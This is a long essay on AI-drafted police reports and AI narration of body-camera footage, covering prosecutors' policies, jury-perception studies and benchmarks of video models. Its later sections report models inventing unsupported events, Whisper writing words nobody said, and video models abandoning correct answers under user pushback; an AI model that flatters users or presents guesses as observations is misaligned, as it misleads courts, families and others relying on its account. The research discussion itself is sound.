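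Nobody can prevent an AI draft from contaminating an officer's memory once he has read it, but a department can take his account beforehand. In the method the white paper suggests, the officer dictates what he remembers, software transcribes and tidies it, and the department keeps the audio. This saves the officer typing, and the observations are still his own. A 2026 follow-up from the ACLU of North Dakota therefore goes too far when it describes some of the problems, including contamination of memory, as "not even theoretically solvable".

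### What prosecutors have told the police

In September 2024 the prosecutors of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, became the first in the country to announce that they would not accept AI-assisted police reports. GeekWire published a memo in which the chief deputy, Daniel Clark, told local police that officers must produce the whole report themselves. Clark was mainly concerned about officers' credibility. His office had seen an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. A busy reviewer could easily miss such an error, and the officer would then swear to a false report. If the defence exposed the error at trial, the officer would have no saved draft to show that the software had made it, and prosecutors might have to disclose the episode whenever the officer testified again.

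Clark also complained that Draft One "alone decides" which parts of the audio are unintelligible. A cockpit transcript marks each doubtful word, but an officer who receives a smooth draft has no marks showing which parts are doubtful.

The memo left open the possibility of accepting AI reports once the technology improved. Another prosecutor, Mary Moriarty of Hennepin County, Minnesota, told Green that police had assured her they would not use AI to write reports. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, took a milder position in September 2026, advising police to "be cautious". On 2 December The Independent called AI reports "a growing concern" as more departments adopt them.

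In autumn 2026, an Arizona judge went further than a warning and released a man whom a state trooper had arrested on suspicion of drink-driving, according to WKJC's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*. The trooper's report mentioned the smell of alcohol on the man's breath, open containers in the car and "six out of six" signs of intoxication. It ended with a note that an AI product called Truleo had helped to generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. The judge said he could not find probable cause because he could not tell whether an AI had written the factual allegations. The prosecution could still go ahead.

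No microphone can record a smell, so that claim has to rest on the trooper's word. But the note covered the whole report and did not identify which sentences he had supplied. Source tags on individual claims might have given the judge what he needed. County prosecutors have since sent police proposed wording for such notes (The Phoenix Focal, *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*, 2026). A better note at the end would not by itself solve this problem.

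### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Police have a good reason to want help writing reports. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on them. Axon says Draft One halves writing time, according to the Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and some departments report larger savings. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, says police in Fort Collins, Colorado, averaged eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without it. The Heber City sergeant told Fox 13 that AI saved him six to eight hours a week.

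Police in Anchorage tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief said they had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them, partly because officers had to review the drafts. Researchers at the University of South Carolina ran a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, and found that officers with the software were no faster.

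The randomised trial is better evidence than the Fort Collins averages because officers in Fort Collins could choose when to use Draft One. They had found that it worked badly in the noisy bar district, so they may have used it mostly for simpler incidents. However, the trial took place in one department in 2024, and newer versions may do better.

The time saved also depends on how carefully officers check the draft. The Arizona department's rules require troopers to compare each draft with the body-camera footage before submitting it. For the Oklahoma City search, that would mean watching nearly an hour of video to avoid 30 to 45 minutes of writing. An officer who saves a lot of time on a long incident has probably skipped this safeguard.

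### What officers write without AI

Supporters of AI-drafted reports can reply that people don't always separate what they saw from what they inferred either. Ferguson told Murphy and O'Brien that human reports also have flaws, and that we don't yet know which kind is more reliable. An officer writing without AI may write "he reached for a gun" as readily as a model would. People wrote the Minneapolis police statement that left out the knee on George Floyd's neck. The ACLU's point about the weakness of memory also applies to an officer who writes his report alone at the end of a shift.

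A draft made from the recording could correct some of this. If the man in the invented clip had shouted "I'm not armed", a transcript would include it even if an officer left it out of his report.

This is a good argument for having an AI describe the recording, but a weak one for putting that description under the officer's name. A department could have the officer give his own account first, then file it alongside a separate description of the recording, with a time and a source for each claim. If the officer remembers a gun in the man's hand and no frame shows one, a lawyer can see the conflict and ask about it. If the officer instead edits an AI draft into a single report, he is likely to settle the conflict himself without anyone else learning of it.

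### Three ways to decline

Declining can mean refusing the whole task, refusing one question, or asking a person for their account before giving the model's. The arguments for each are different, and a model that treats them as one policy will refuse far too much.

Refusing outright makes the most sense when the text will be taken as eyewitness testimony. If a user uploads the invented clip and asks the model to "write my statement about what I saw", the model has no access to what he saw, and anything it writes may replace his memory. It can offer to write down his own account instead. This doesn't apply to a journalist who asks for a description of the clip, because she won't be claiming to have been there.

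A model can decline to answer one question about a recording, usually who someone is or who was at fault, and still describe the rest. It has to distinguish between what the recording doesn't establish and what the model is withholding. "The clip does not show who fired" is a useful answer. Declining to name a bystander whose face is clear is a refusal, justified by the harm that naming them could cause. A wrong name on a video of a shooting could send angry strangers to an innocent person's home, and a correct one could expose a witness.

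Questions of fault usually involve a rule, and often facts from outside the recording. A model can leave the verdict on a crash to others and still report the colour of the light and the moment the car crossed the line. It should also explain why it stops there. A reader who sees only "I can't say who was at fault" may conclude that the footage is balanced, even when it strongly favours one driver.

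Asking for the user's account first only delays the description. The model can ask whether the user was at the event and, if so, suggest that he write down or record what he remembers before reading further. This takes a few minutes and answers the ACLU's objection about memory. It doesn't help if the user has already watched the clip several times, and it would needlessly delay a lawyer or reporter who was never there. It also relies on the user's honesty, though a false account is easier to expose if he gives it before he knows what the camera recorded.

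### Who pays for a refusal

A model that declines to narrate usually tells the person to watch the footage. That advice is useless to a blind woman who wants to know what happened in a video of her brother's arrest. A deaf viewer can see the man fall but needs a text description of the shout and the bangs. Some relatives of a person who died on camera want to know what the recording contains so that they never have to watch it. If the model refuses, these people have to rely on a friend's description or the police press release, and neither is likely to separate observation from inference as carefully as a well-designed model could.

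If one system refuses, people may also turn to a worse one. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. He acknowledged using AI, and his department had no AI policy of its own. An officer who pastes his notes into a general chatbot gets a draft without Draft One's prompts for missing details or its box declaring that AI helped to write it. A ban on only the official product would still let officers do this, and prosecutors would find it harder to detect.

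Someone who needs a video described may also have a memory of the event that needs protecting. If the blind woman was standing beside her brother when the police arrived, she may be an important witness to what the officers said. The model can ask her to record what she remembers before it describes the whole video.

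## Whether viewers agree on where observation ends

A model that describes a recording must distinguish its observations from its inferences, whether it reports only what is perceptible or labels its statements by confidence or source. Both approaches assume that people who watch the same recording would draw this line in roughly the same place. The best-known reason to doubt that assumption comes from a recording of a car chase.

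### A car chase in Georgia

Just before 11 p.m. on 29 March 2001, police outside Atlanta clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. He refused to stop. About six minutes and nine miles later, an officer named Timothy Scott deliberately drove into the back of Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, arguing that Scott had used unreasonable force. Cameras in the police cars had recorded the chase.

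In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), U.S. Supreme Court justices watched the same video of a car chase and disagreed about what it showed. Harris, the driver, had sued a police officer, and a federal appeals court thought a jury should decide the case. At that stage the appeals court had to take Harris's side of any factual dispute, and on his account he had stayed in control, slowed for turns and usually used his indicators. Eight of the nine justices ruled for the officer. Justice Scalia compared the video to "a Hollywood-style car chase of the most frightening sort" and wrote that no reasonable jury could have believed Harris. The Supreme Court put the video on its website and said it was happy to let it "speak for itself". Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the video confirmed the appeals court's account. He suggested that his younger colleagues would have reacted more calmly if they had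 learned to drive on two-lane roads.

Much of what the two courts wrote can both be true, since a driver can cross a double yellow line with his indicator on. They disagreed most directly about the other cars. Scalia wrote that Harris forced them onto the shoulder, while the appeals court said he ran nobody off the road. Viewers can see whether a car is on the shoulder, but the video may not show why it went there, because drivers also pull over for sirens. The judges mostly disagreed about cause and danger, which are inferences, though the majority wrote as if it were reporting what was on the screen.

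One exchange fits this explanation less well. At the hearing, Justice Breyer listed things he had seen on the video, including Harris swerving around oncoming cars and going through a red light. Harris's lawyer replied, "Well, I didn't see that." Running a red light is about as plain an event as a viewer can observe on video. But the lawyer had a client to defend, so his answer is weak evidence about what ordinary viewers would see.

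### What 1,350 Americans concluded

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, took up the court's invitation by showing the chase to about 1,350 American adults from an online panel. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, such as Harris's speed and Scott's knowledge that ramming the car could kill Harris. They then watched about six minutes of colour footage and answered five questions as if they were jurors. The copy on the court's website was black and white, so anyone using it to check whether Harris had run a red light could not have seen the light's colour.

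Most participants sided with the court. About 75% agreed that the danger justified ending the chase in a way that put Harris's life at risk. 74% blamed Harris more than the police, 19% blamed them equally and 8% blamed the police more. Participants were much more divided over whether the chase had been worth the danger to the public, and 45% said it had not. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of the answers to estimate that over 85% of Americans would agree that Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death.

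Black participants, Democrats, liberals, people on low incomes and people from the Northeast were more likely to dissent and take Harris's side. So were egalitarians, whom the researchers contrasted with "hierarchs", people more comfortable with traditional ranks and roles. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Groups compared | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The chase wasn't worth the danger | Deadly force was justified |
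|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 4.42 / 5.03 | 3.87 / 3.04 | 3.51 / 4.55 |
| Democrats / Republicans | 4.85 / 5.14 | 3.55 / 2.70 | 4.07 / 4.82 |
| Liberals / conservatives | 4.74 / 5.15 | 3.45 / 2.87 | 4.01 / 4.80 |
| Egalitarians / hierarchs | 4.90 / 5.05 | 3.52 / 2.84 | 4.14 / 4.73 |

In every row the gap is smallest for the question about Harris's driving and larger for the questions about what the police should have done. Part of this may be an artefact, because averages near the top of a scale leave less room for a gap. But we would also expect this pattern if people disagree more as a claim goes further beyond what they can see.

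Combining characteristics makes the divisions sharper. The researchers estimated that 93% of people like "Ron", a rich, conservative white man from Arizona, would agree that Harris endangered the public, compared with 67% of people like "Linda", a liberal black woman in Philadelphia on a modest salary. On whether deadly force was justified, the estimates were 87% and about 35%. Still, someone's background gave only a rough idea of their answers, since all the characteristics in the model together accounted for between 4% and 14% of the variation.

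The study's main weakness as a guide to where observation ends is that none of its five questions was about an observation. "Great risk of death" is a judgment about what might have happened. The researchers didn't ask whether Harris crossed the yellow line, whether his brake lights came on or whether a traffic light was red. Their results are good evidence that the court was wrong to treat danger and blame as things any reasonable person would see, but viewers who disagreed about both might still have agreed about these details.

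People with the same training can disagree too. In *The ruling from the field stands?*, Mousseau, Charbonneau and colleagues showed 43 officers in Quebec one body-camera recording of police using force, and the officers interpreted parts of it differently. They also describe earlier experiments in which most police officers approved of an officer's use of force on video but members of the public did not, mainly because the two groups differed over how threatening the suspect was.

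### The same shooting in slow motion

Agreement among people who watched a recording in the same way means less if the way it is played changes what viewers report. In 2016 Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested this with a video of a robbery that ended in a shooting. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), people who watched in slow motion were more likely to think that the robber had fired on purpose and not by reflex. The researchers used the answers to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve, and found that 39 were unanimous for conviction before any discussion at normal speed, compared with 150 in slow motion.

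Slow motion seems to work by making it look as if the robber had more time to think. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that viewers rated how much time he had to assess the situation, from 0 (almost none) to 100 (a lot), at an average of 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion. Telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect on perceived intent but did not remove it. Showing both versions also helped only partly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?* reports that simulated juries that saw both were still about 55% more likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder.

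Studies of how slow motion affects football referees have produced mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion raised the odds of a more severe sanction. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, showed 60 incidents to 80 match officials from England's top two divisions. The officials judged 53.8% of the contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Slow motion made yellow-card fouls look milder and red-card fouls look worse, which helped officials tell the two apart.

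Mather and Breivik point out that the sports experiment by Caruso's team used a single American football tackle and non-expert viewers. Slow motion therefore probably doesn't make every action look more deliberate, and its effect may depend on the clip and on who is watching. Slow motion can also change which person seems to be acting. *Slow motion in films and video clips* cites an analysis of footage of police beating the motorist Rodney King. According to that analysis, slow motion made the violence look less harmful and King look more active.

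Football's rule-makers advise officials to use slow motion only for "facts", such as the point of contact or whether the ball went out of play, and to judge the "intensity" of an offence at normal speed.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took a more relaxed view in *State v. Knight* (December 2024). Two men accused of a robbery behind a deli said they were not the robbers. The main video lasted about six seconds and showed four men passing a partly blocked window for about two seconds. During deliberations, the jury asked to see the video again in slow motion and with pauses, and the judge agreed. *NJ Supreme Court Rules Slow Motion Video Did Not Prejudice Defendants* reports that the justices found nothing wrong with this, reasoning that slow motion had not altered the evidence because "It was the same exact video".

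That is true of the frames, but the experiment by Caruso's team suggests that the same frames can lead jurors to a different conclusion. The decision is easier to defend on its own facts, because the dispute was about who the men were, and slowing down a two-second glimpse helps with that. The justices also endorsed a list of factors for judges to consider, including whether the video bears on a dispute about intent. A judge could use that factor to refuse slow motion in a case like Dante Allen's, where the question was whether Allen had meant to fire.

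### The same act from another camera

Camera position affects judgments of intent too. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 people, all using silent video. In two of them, one actor bumped into another while a body camera on the first actor's chest and a camera three metres away recorded the same moment. Viewers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the bump was intentional. With male actors, the average was 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the other camera. With female actors, the averages were 2.79 and 3.58.

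The researchers think this happens because a body camera usually shows less of the person wearing it than an outside camera would, and viewers pay less attention to someone they see less of. In the 393 police videos they analysed, the officer was on screen for an average of 37% of the body-camera footage and 54% of the dashboard footage. They tested the idea with acts that were obviously deliberate, such as kicking over a bin. The average rating was 4.97 when the body camera showed nothing of the wearer and 6.46 when it showed the wearer's arms or feet, about the same as the 6.40 for the outside view. Adding the wearer's name and photograph in a later experiment made almost no difference.

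In the last experiment, Illinois residents read a police report about a driver who crashed after an officer startled him. Of those who then saw the body-camera video, 49% would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 71% of those who saw the dashboard video. The link between perceived intent and willingness to charge is uncertain here, because people who had only the report gave the lowest ratings of intent but were the most willing to charge the officer. The first study in a later paper, *Look there!*, gives some independent support to the basic finding about camera position.

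This matters for the invented clip because an officer's body camera recorded it. If that officer fired, he may be the least visible person in the recording, and viewers may attribute less intent to him than to the man they can see turning and reaching. A neighbour's video of the same shooting from across the street could leave a different impression.

A model's designers make this kind of choice when they decide how many frames it receives. The policy brief *Producing and interpreting body-worn video* (2026) warns that newer technology may move such decisions from officers to automated systems without making them easier to see.

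All these experiments measured judgments such as intent, severity and blame. They did not test whether viewers still agreed that the gun went off or that one person bumped into another. They are therefore a good reason for a model not to present intent as visible, but not evidence that people disagree about movements.

### Does all seeing involve interpretation?

Some philosophers would say the line between observation and inference is impossible to draw even in principle. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believes the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler, who believes the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun. Hanson called observation "theory-laden", meaning that what people see depends partly on what they already believe.

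Even "he turns" needs interpretation. A viewer has to take some patches of colour for a man, take the shapes in successive frames for the same man, and attribute the change to his movement rather than to the camera swinging on the officer's chest. Kahan and colleagues make a political version of the argument, writing that facts "speak for themselves" only against a background of existing beliefs, which differ systematically between groups. People are also bad at noticing this in themselves. Psychologists call the belief that one sees the world neutrally, and that other reasonable people will see it the same way, "naive realism". If the objection is right, a model that claims to report only observations may be presenting one group's way of seeing as everyone's.

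The usual reply is that observation does involve concepts, but some concepts are more open to dispute than others. Kepler and Tycho could agree that the gap between the sun and the horizon was growing, because their theories don't differ on what a gap is. The man's family and the police have the same concepts of a hand and a waist. A difference of degree is still enough to draw a usable line, just as a town can set a time for switching on its street lights although dusk has no exact beginning. The philosopher W. V. Quine drew such a line in 1969, when he defined an observation sentence, roughly, as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when their senses receive the same stimulation. His definition allows for interpretation as long as everyone interprets in the same way.

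I think the reply works against the claim that no line is possible, but it makes agreement do too much.

Viewers can all make the same inference. People readily attribute intentions to moving geometric shapes, and *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* notes that several studies have found much the same ranking of which movements look most intentional. Even if every viewer says that a triangle is chasing a circle, they have inferred a purpose that the triangle does not have.

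### Turns, lunges, attacks

At least three tests could decide whether a claim counts as an observation. The first, which is the definition used so far, is whether the claim can be checked at a named moment of the recording. The second is whether it is free of reasonable dispute, as *State v. Watson* requires of a narrator. The third is whether nearly all viewers accept it, including those from opposed groups. Suppose a clip shows a man beside a car moving quickly toward an officer.

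| Test | "He turns" | "He lunges" | "He attacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable at a named moment | Passes if his body rotates against a fixed background | Passes only in part: the speed and direction are visible, but a stumble could look the same | Fails, because it depends on his purpose |
| Not reasonably disputed | Depends on the case | Fails if he says he tripped and the footage allows it | Passes if both sides accept it |
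| Accepted by nearly all viewers across opposed groups | Probably passes | Probably fails | Probably fails here, but might pass for an unprovoked beating |

The bottom row is guesswork until somebody asks the viewers.

Checkability is the only one of these tests that a model can apply from the recording alone. It also helps the model reword a description that fails. "He lunges" can become "he moves quickly towards the officer", which keeps the part that anyone can confirm. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as confirmation, and a person who is sure he saw a lunge will say he has confirmed it.

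The dispute test is better at finding the claims that need care, but it sorts them by whether people dispute them, not by what the video shows. It can exclude a plain movement from observation, as it did in the Allen case, and it would count "he attacks" as observation if the man admitted the attack and disputed only how badly he had hurt the officer.

Requiring agreement across opposed groups guards against any one viewer's naive realism, including that of the people who write a model's instructions. But a popular inference can still pass, as the triangle example shows, and nobody can survey the public about each new video. The requirement is more useful for testing vocabulary in advance. If people who trust the police and people who distrust them use "turns" for the same clips but "lunges" for different ones, a developer has a good reason to steer a model away from "lunges". The model can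 then apply the checkability test to each recording and treat any sign of a dispute as a reason to give the exact frames.

### What a large study would have to show

Kahan and colleagues ask how large, how intense and how uniform across groups agreement must be before a court can decide a case without a jury. Researchers studying observation would face the same question, and they could not answer it with an overall percentage alone. Black participants made up 6% of Kahan and colleagues' original sample, so a claim that all of them rejected and everyone else accepted would still have had 94% support. A sensible standard might be 95% agreement overall and at least 90% in every group.

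Measuring how often viewers agree on where observation ends requires many participants. To estimate an agreement rate of about 95% to within two percentage points, a study needs roughly 456 viewers from each group for each clip (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02²). The car-chase study had about 80 black participants and used only one video, and the referee experiments show how risky it is to generalise from one clip.

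Viewers would need to judge claims ranging from "his hand moves to his waist" to "he meant to shoot". For each claim, they should be able to answer that the clip shows it, shows otherwise, or doesn't settle it. Two people may both believe that the man was reaching for a gun but disagree about whether the video shows it, and a yes-or-no question would hide that disagreement. Viewers should also be able to pause and step through the frames, so that missing a detail such as a brake light isn't mistaken for disputing it. Different viewers should see different playback speeds and camera angles. The questions should be worded carefully, because people tend to repeat a researcher's terms when they describe what they saw.

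If viewers in every group agreed almost completely about movements, at every speed and from every angle, and agreement then dropped sharply at "reaches for something", a model could safely treat observations as a separate class. If agreement declined steadily, any cut-off would be arbitrary, and a model would do better to show how far each claim goes beyond the picture. The worst result for treating observations as a separate class would be opposed groups who still disagreed about the hand with the frame paused in front of them. A model that reported the movement as a plain fact would then be taking a side, and it would have to give the frame and say that viewers read it differently.

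## Whether models can tell what they perceived from what they guessed

Even if every viewer agreed on where observation ends, a model would need two abilities to mark that line correctly. It has to perceive the recording well, because if it mistakes a phone for a gun, tagging the claim "picture, 0:31" doesn't fix the error. It also has to keep track of where each claim came from, so that it doesn't report seeing a gun when it only heard someone shout about one. Researchers have tested both abilities, though rarely on the same recordings.

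### Drawn weapons on police video

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of perception. It uses 185 hours of public body-camera footage from three American states and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help in clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute. A viewer can check each of these actions at a specific moment in the footage, so a wrong answer is usually a failure of perception rather than a dispute about interpretation.

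According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the best of the 12 models tested identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. The label "Weapon Out", which matters most in a shooting, was especially hard, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, blames the models' training videos, which are staged, well lit and clear. Body camera footage is grainy, blurred and fast-moving.

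The 12 models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5-VL and Llama-VID. All of these date from 2025 or earlier, so 77% is a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. The researchers also didn't test the specialised products that police departments buy.

The closest results for newer models come from Mustafa and Husain, who tested three models released in 2026 and their own pipeline on their 27 British recordings. The scores aren't comparable with the American ones because these systems had to list events and write a transcript, which is harder than choosing a label.

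| System | Reported events the footage did not support | Word error rate | Utterances given to the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own pipeline | 13.6% | 5.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |

The last two columns are the most informative for source tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about eight errors per hundred words, yet it missed almost a third of utterances or attributed them to the wrong kind of speaker (officer, member of the public or other). A transcript can get most of the words right and still attribute an officer's "he's got a gun" to a bystander. Event detection was also worse in noise, with a best score of 49.7 out of 100 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowds, compared with 63.1 overall.

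An AI judge decided which events the footage supported. It agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events, so the first column is probably about right, though the researchers ran each system only once. A less obvious problem is that the recordings and their news coverage are public. A model trained on a news story about an incident could describe it correctly without perceiving much, and readers couldn't tell this from the description.

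### Easy pictures that current models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026, on 544 questions that are easy for most people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half come with a still image, and none with video.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many mistakes involved something partly hidden, as a hand at a waistband often is. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports similar weaknesses on 2,876 perception questions that people find easy.

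On a single try, the top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times out of four. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%.

The stricter standard is closer to what a narration requires, because a narration contains many claims and one false claim can ruin it. The plain description of the invented clip has six observations. If a model gets each one right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right 0.97⁶, or 83%, of the time. About one narration in six would contain a false observation. Independence is a reasonable assumption, since failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. The 97% is more doubtful.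 It could be too high, because night-time video is harder than a clear photograph, or too low, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

Longer reasoning does little to improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions and by 3.1 points on visual ones. Telling a model to think carefully about what is in the man's hand is therefore unlikely to help much if it misperceived the frame.

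Users also can't easily guess when this has happened. Models did worst on the visual questions, where people did best, so a picture that seems obvious to a user may be the kind that a model misreads.

When models misperceive something, they usually don't warn the reader by hedging. An AI judge found doubts or alternatives in 39% of the failed cases from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. A second judge put Anthropic's figure at 26% but ranked the three companies in the same order. Nobody counted hedges in the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

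Another way to find guesses is to ask the same question several times and distrust any answer that changes. This would catch only some guesses, because roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

### Telling a picture from a caption

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of where information came from "source monitoring". People often fail at it, such as when they remember seeing something they only heard about. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) tested a simple version of this ability in 11 open models. They paired each photograph with a caption that described something else, such as a person riding a horse, and asked what was in either the image or the caption. Because the two had nothing in common, the researchers could tell from each answer which source the model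 had used.

They scored the models on selectivity:

selectivity = (answers from the requested source − answers from the other source) ÷ all valid answers

An answer is valid if it clearly comes from either the image or the caption. A score of 1 means the model always used the requested source, 0 means it used both equally often, and −1 means it always used the wrong one. A model that took 90 of 100 answers from the right source and 10 from the wrong one would score 0.8, which sounds high for a 10% error rate.

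The best models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored close to 1. Many smaller models did poorly, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero, possibly because it always receives the image first.

Hua and colleagues then investigated how three of the better models did this. Software usually puts markers around each input, such as special tokens at the start and end of an image and the word "Caption" before the text. If the models depended only on these markers, removing them would reduce selectivity to about zero, and swapping them would make it negative. Selectivity fell in both cases but stayed above zero, so the models relied more on the content than on the markers.

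When the markers were removed or swapped, the models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on captions fell to about chance. Inside a model, image tokens look quite different from word tokens, whereas a caption looks like the other text in the prompt. The word used for the text also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed a marker to find "the text" but relied heavily on one to find "the caption" or "the document".

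This suggests that a good model can probably distinguish the picture from words when it tags sources. It may have much more trouble distinguishing a speaker's words from an outside document if it receives both as text. In the invented case, these are the transcript, which contains "gun!", and the police press release, which mentions a handgun. A developer should label each one clearly and repeat the label on every piece if the software splits long documents.

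The models had to retrieve something from a named source, so even a perfect selectivity score wouldn't show that they can name the source of a claim they have already made. The mismatched captions also made the task easier than real footage would. A caption that mentions a horse is hard to confuse with a picture that has no horse, but the shout, the press release and the dark shape on the ground are harder to tell apart because they all suggest the same gun.

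### Recognising a guess

The model's own inferences are the hardest to tag, because no separate input corresponds to them. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) imitated an inference by planting a concept directly in a model's internal activity, then asked the model to list what was visible in an image and what had been planted. With the paper's usual prompt, the model correctly separated the planted concept from the image in 34.7% of trials and reported it as visible in 23%.

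Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Removing one sentence that explained the difference between thoughts and images cut the success rate to 10%, and the model reported the injected concept as visible in 65% of trials. Asking for the injected concept first cut the success rate to zero. The models also failed in different ways. An unrelated object in the picture made the task harder for Gemma-3-27B and easier for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

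A planted concept is an artificial stand-in for a guess, and a model may keep better track of conclusions it reached in the ordinary way. But the experiment suggests that the results from a form with an "inference" field may depend on the wording of its instructions and the order of its fields, so developers need to test both on clips where the right tags are known.

A model can also use its own earlier sentences as a source. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's access to an image at different points in its answer. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had written down the details it needed, but the effect was smaller afterwards because the model could work from its own text. Most of these tests used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, and the two models tested are no longer recent.

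If the same thing happens with footage, an early mistake can spread. Once a model has written "he reaches for a gun", a later sentence about "the gun on the ground" may be based on those words and not on the frame at 0:31. It would then be wrong to tag the later sentence "picture", even if every other tag were correct. The system that Keita and colleagues built for the Rochester police offers some protection because it has to process a window of footage again before citing it. It would offer more if the second run did not include the first description.

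### Words that nobody said

Labeling words as a speaker's is useful only if someone said them. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition model, sometimes writes sentences that aren't in the audio. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech. As Zolkepli (2026) recounts in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, about 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or gave a false impression of authority. Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer.

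Newer tests have concentrated on audio with no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. Zolkepli found that the large-v3 version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. A 2025 study by Barański and colleagues found a lower rate of 40.3% for the same version, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). These rates depend on which clips researchers choose and what they count as output. Whisper failed on every clip in Zolkepli's test if a lone full stop counts.

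The 1% and the 61.9% don't conflict, because the AphasiaBank recordings are mostly speech. The rate for body-camera footage depends on how much of the audio is noise. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for this kind of failure and found it in 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates and 54.7% of clips from a noisy YouTube collection, which is more like what a body camera records on a street at night.

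The cause is the same tendency that produces "reaches for a gun" from a hand movement. A component of Whisper predicts likely text from the audio, and when the audio contains no speech, it writes text that is common in its training material, typically something like "Thank you for watching." In the invented clip, several seconds of wind and footsteps may separate the fall from the appearance of the dark object. Whisper could fill them with a sentence that nobody said, and a language model given only the transcript could not tell. The Heber City frog was a different failure, because the film was playing in the room.

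Making the model write less is not enough, because it can also miss real speech. A version of Whisper tuned on Malay and on audio without speech wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it also recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the standard version. It is safer to run a separate program that detects only whether anyone is speaking. If it detects no voice at 0:27 but the transcript has a sentence there, someone should listen to the recording before relying on that sentence.

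### Questions and soundtracks that lead the model

A model may perceive something correctly and then change its answer because the user disagrees. *Flattery in Motion* (Zhou, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 367 videos and nine versions of six video models. On average, the models abandoned 27.8% of their initially correct answers under pressure. Gemini 1.5 Pro abandoned 58% of its correct answers when the user strongly disagreed. Asking only "Are you sure?" made the models abandon about 24% of theirs on average.

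These rates are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because the models are old now and the researchers deliberately chose videos that easily misled one of them, the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL. Larger models in the same family were also misled less often. The rate fell from about 30% for the smaller version of InternVL 2.5 to 21% for the larger.

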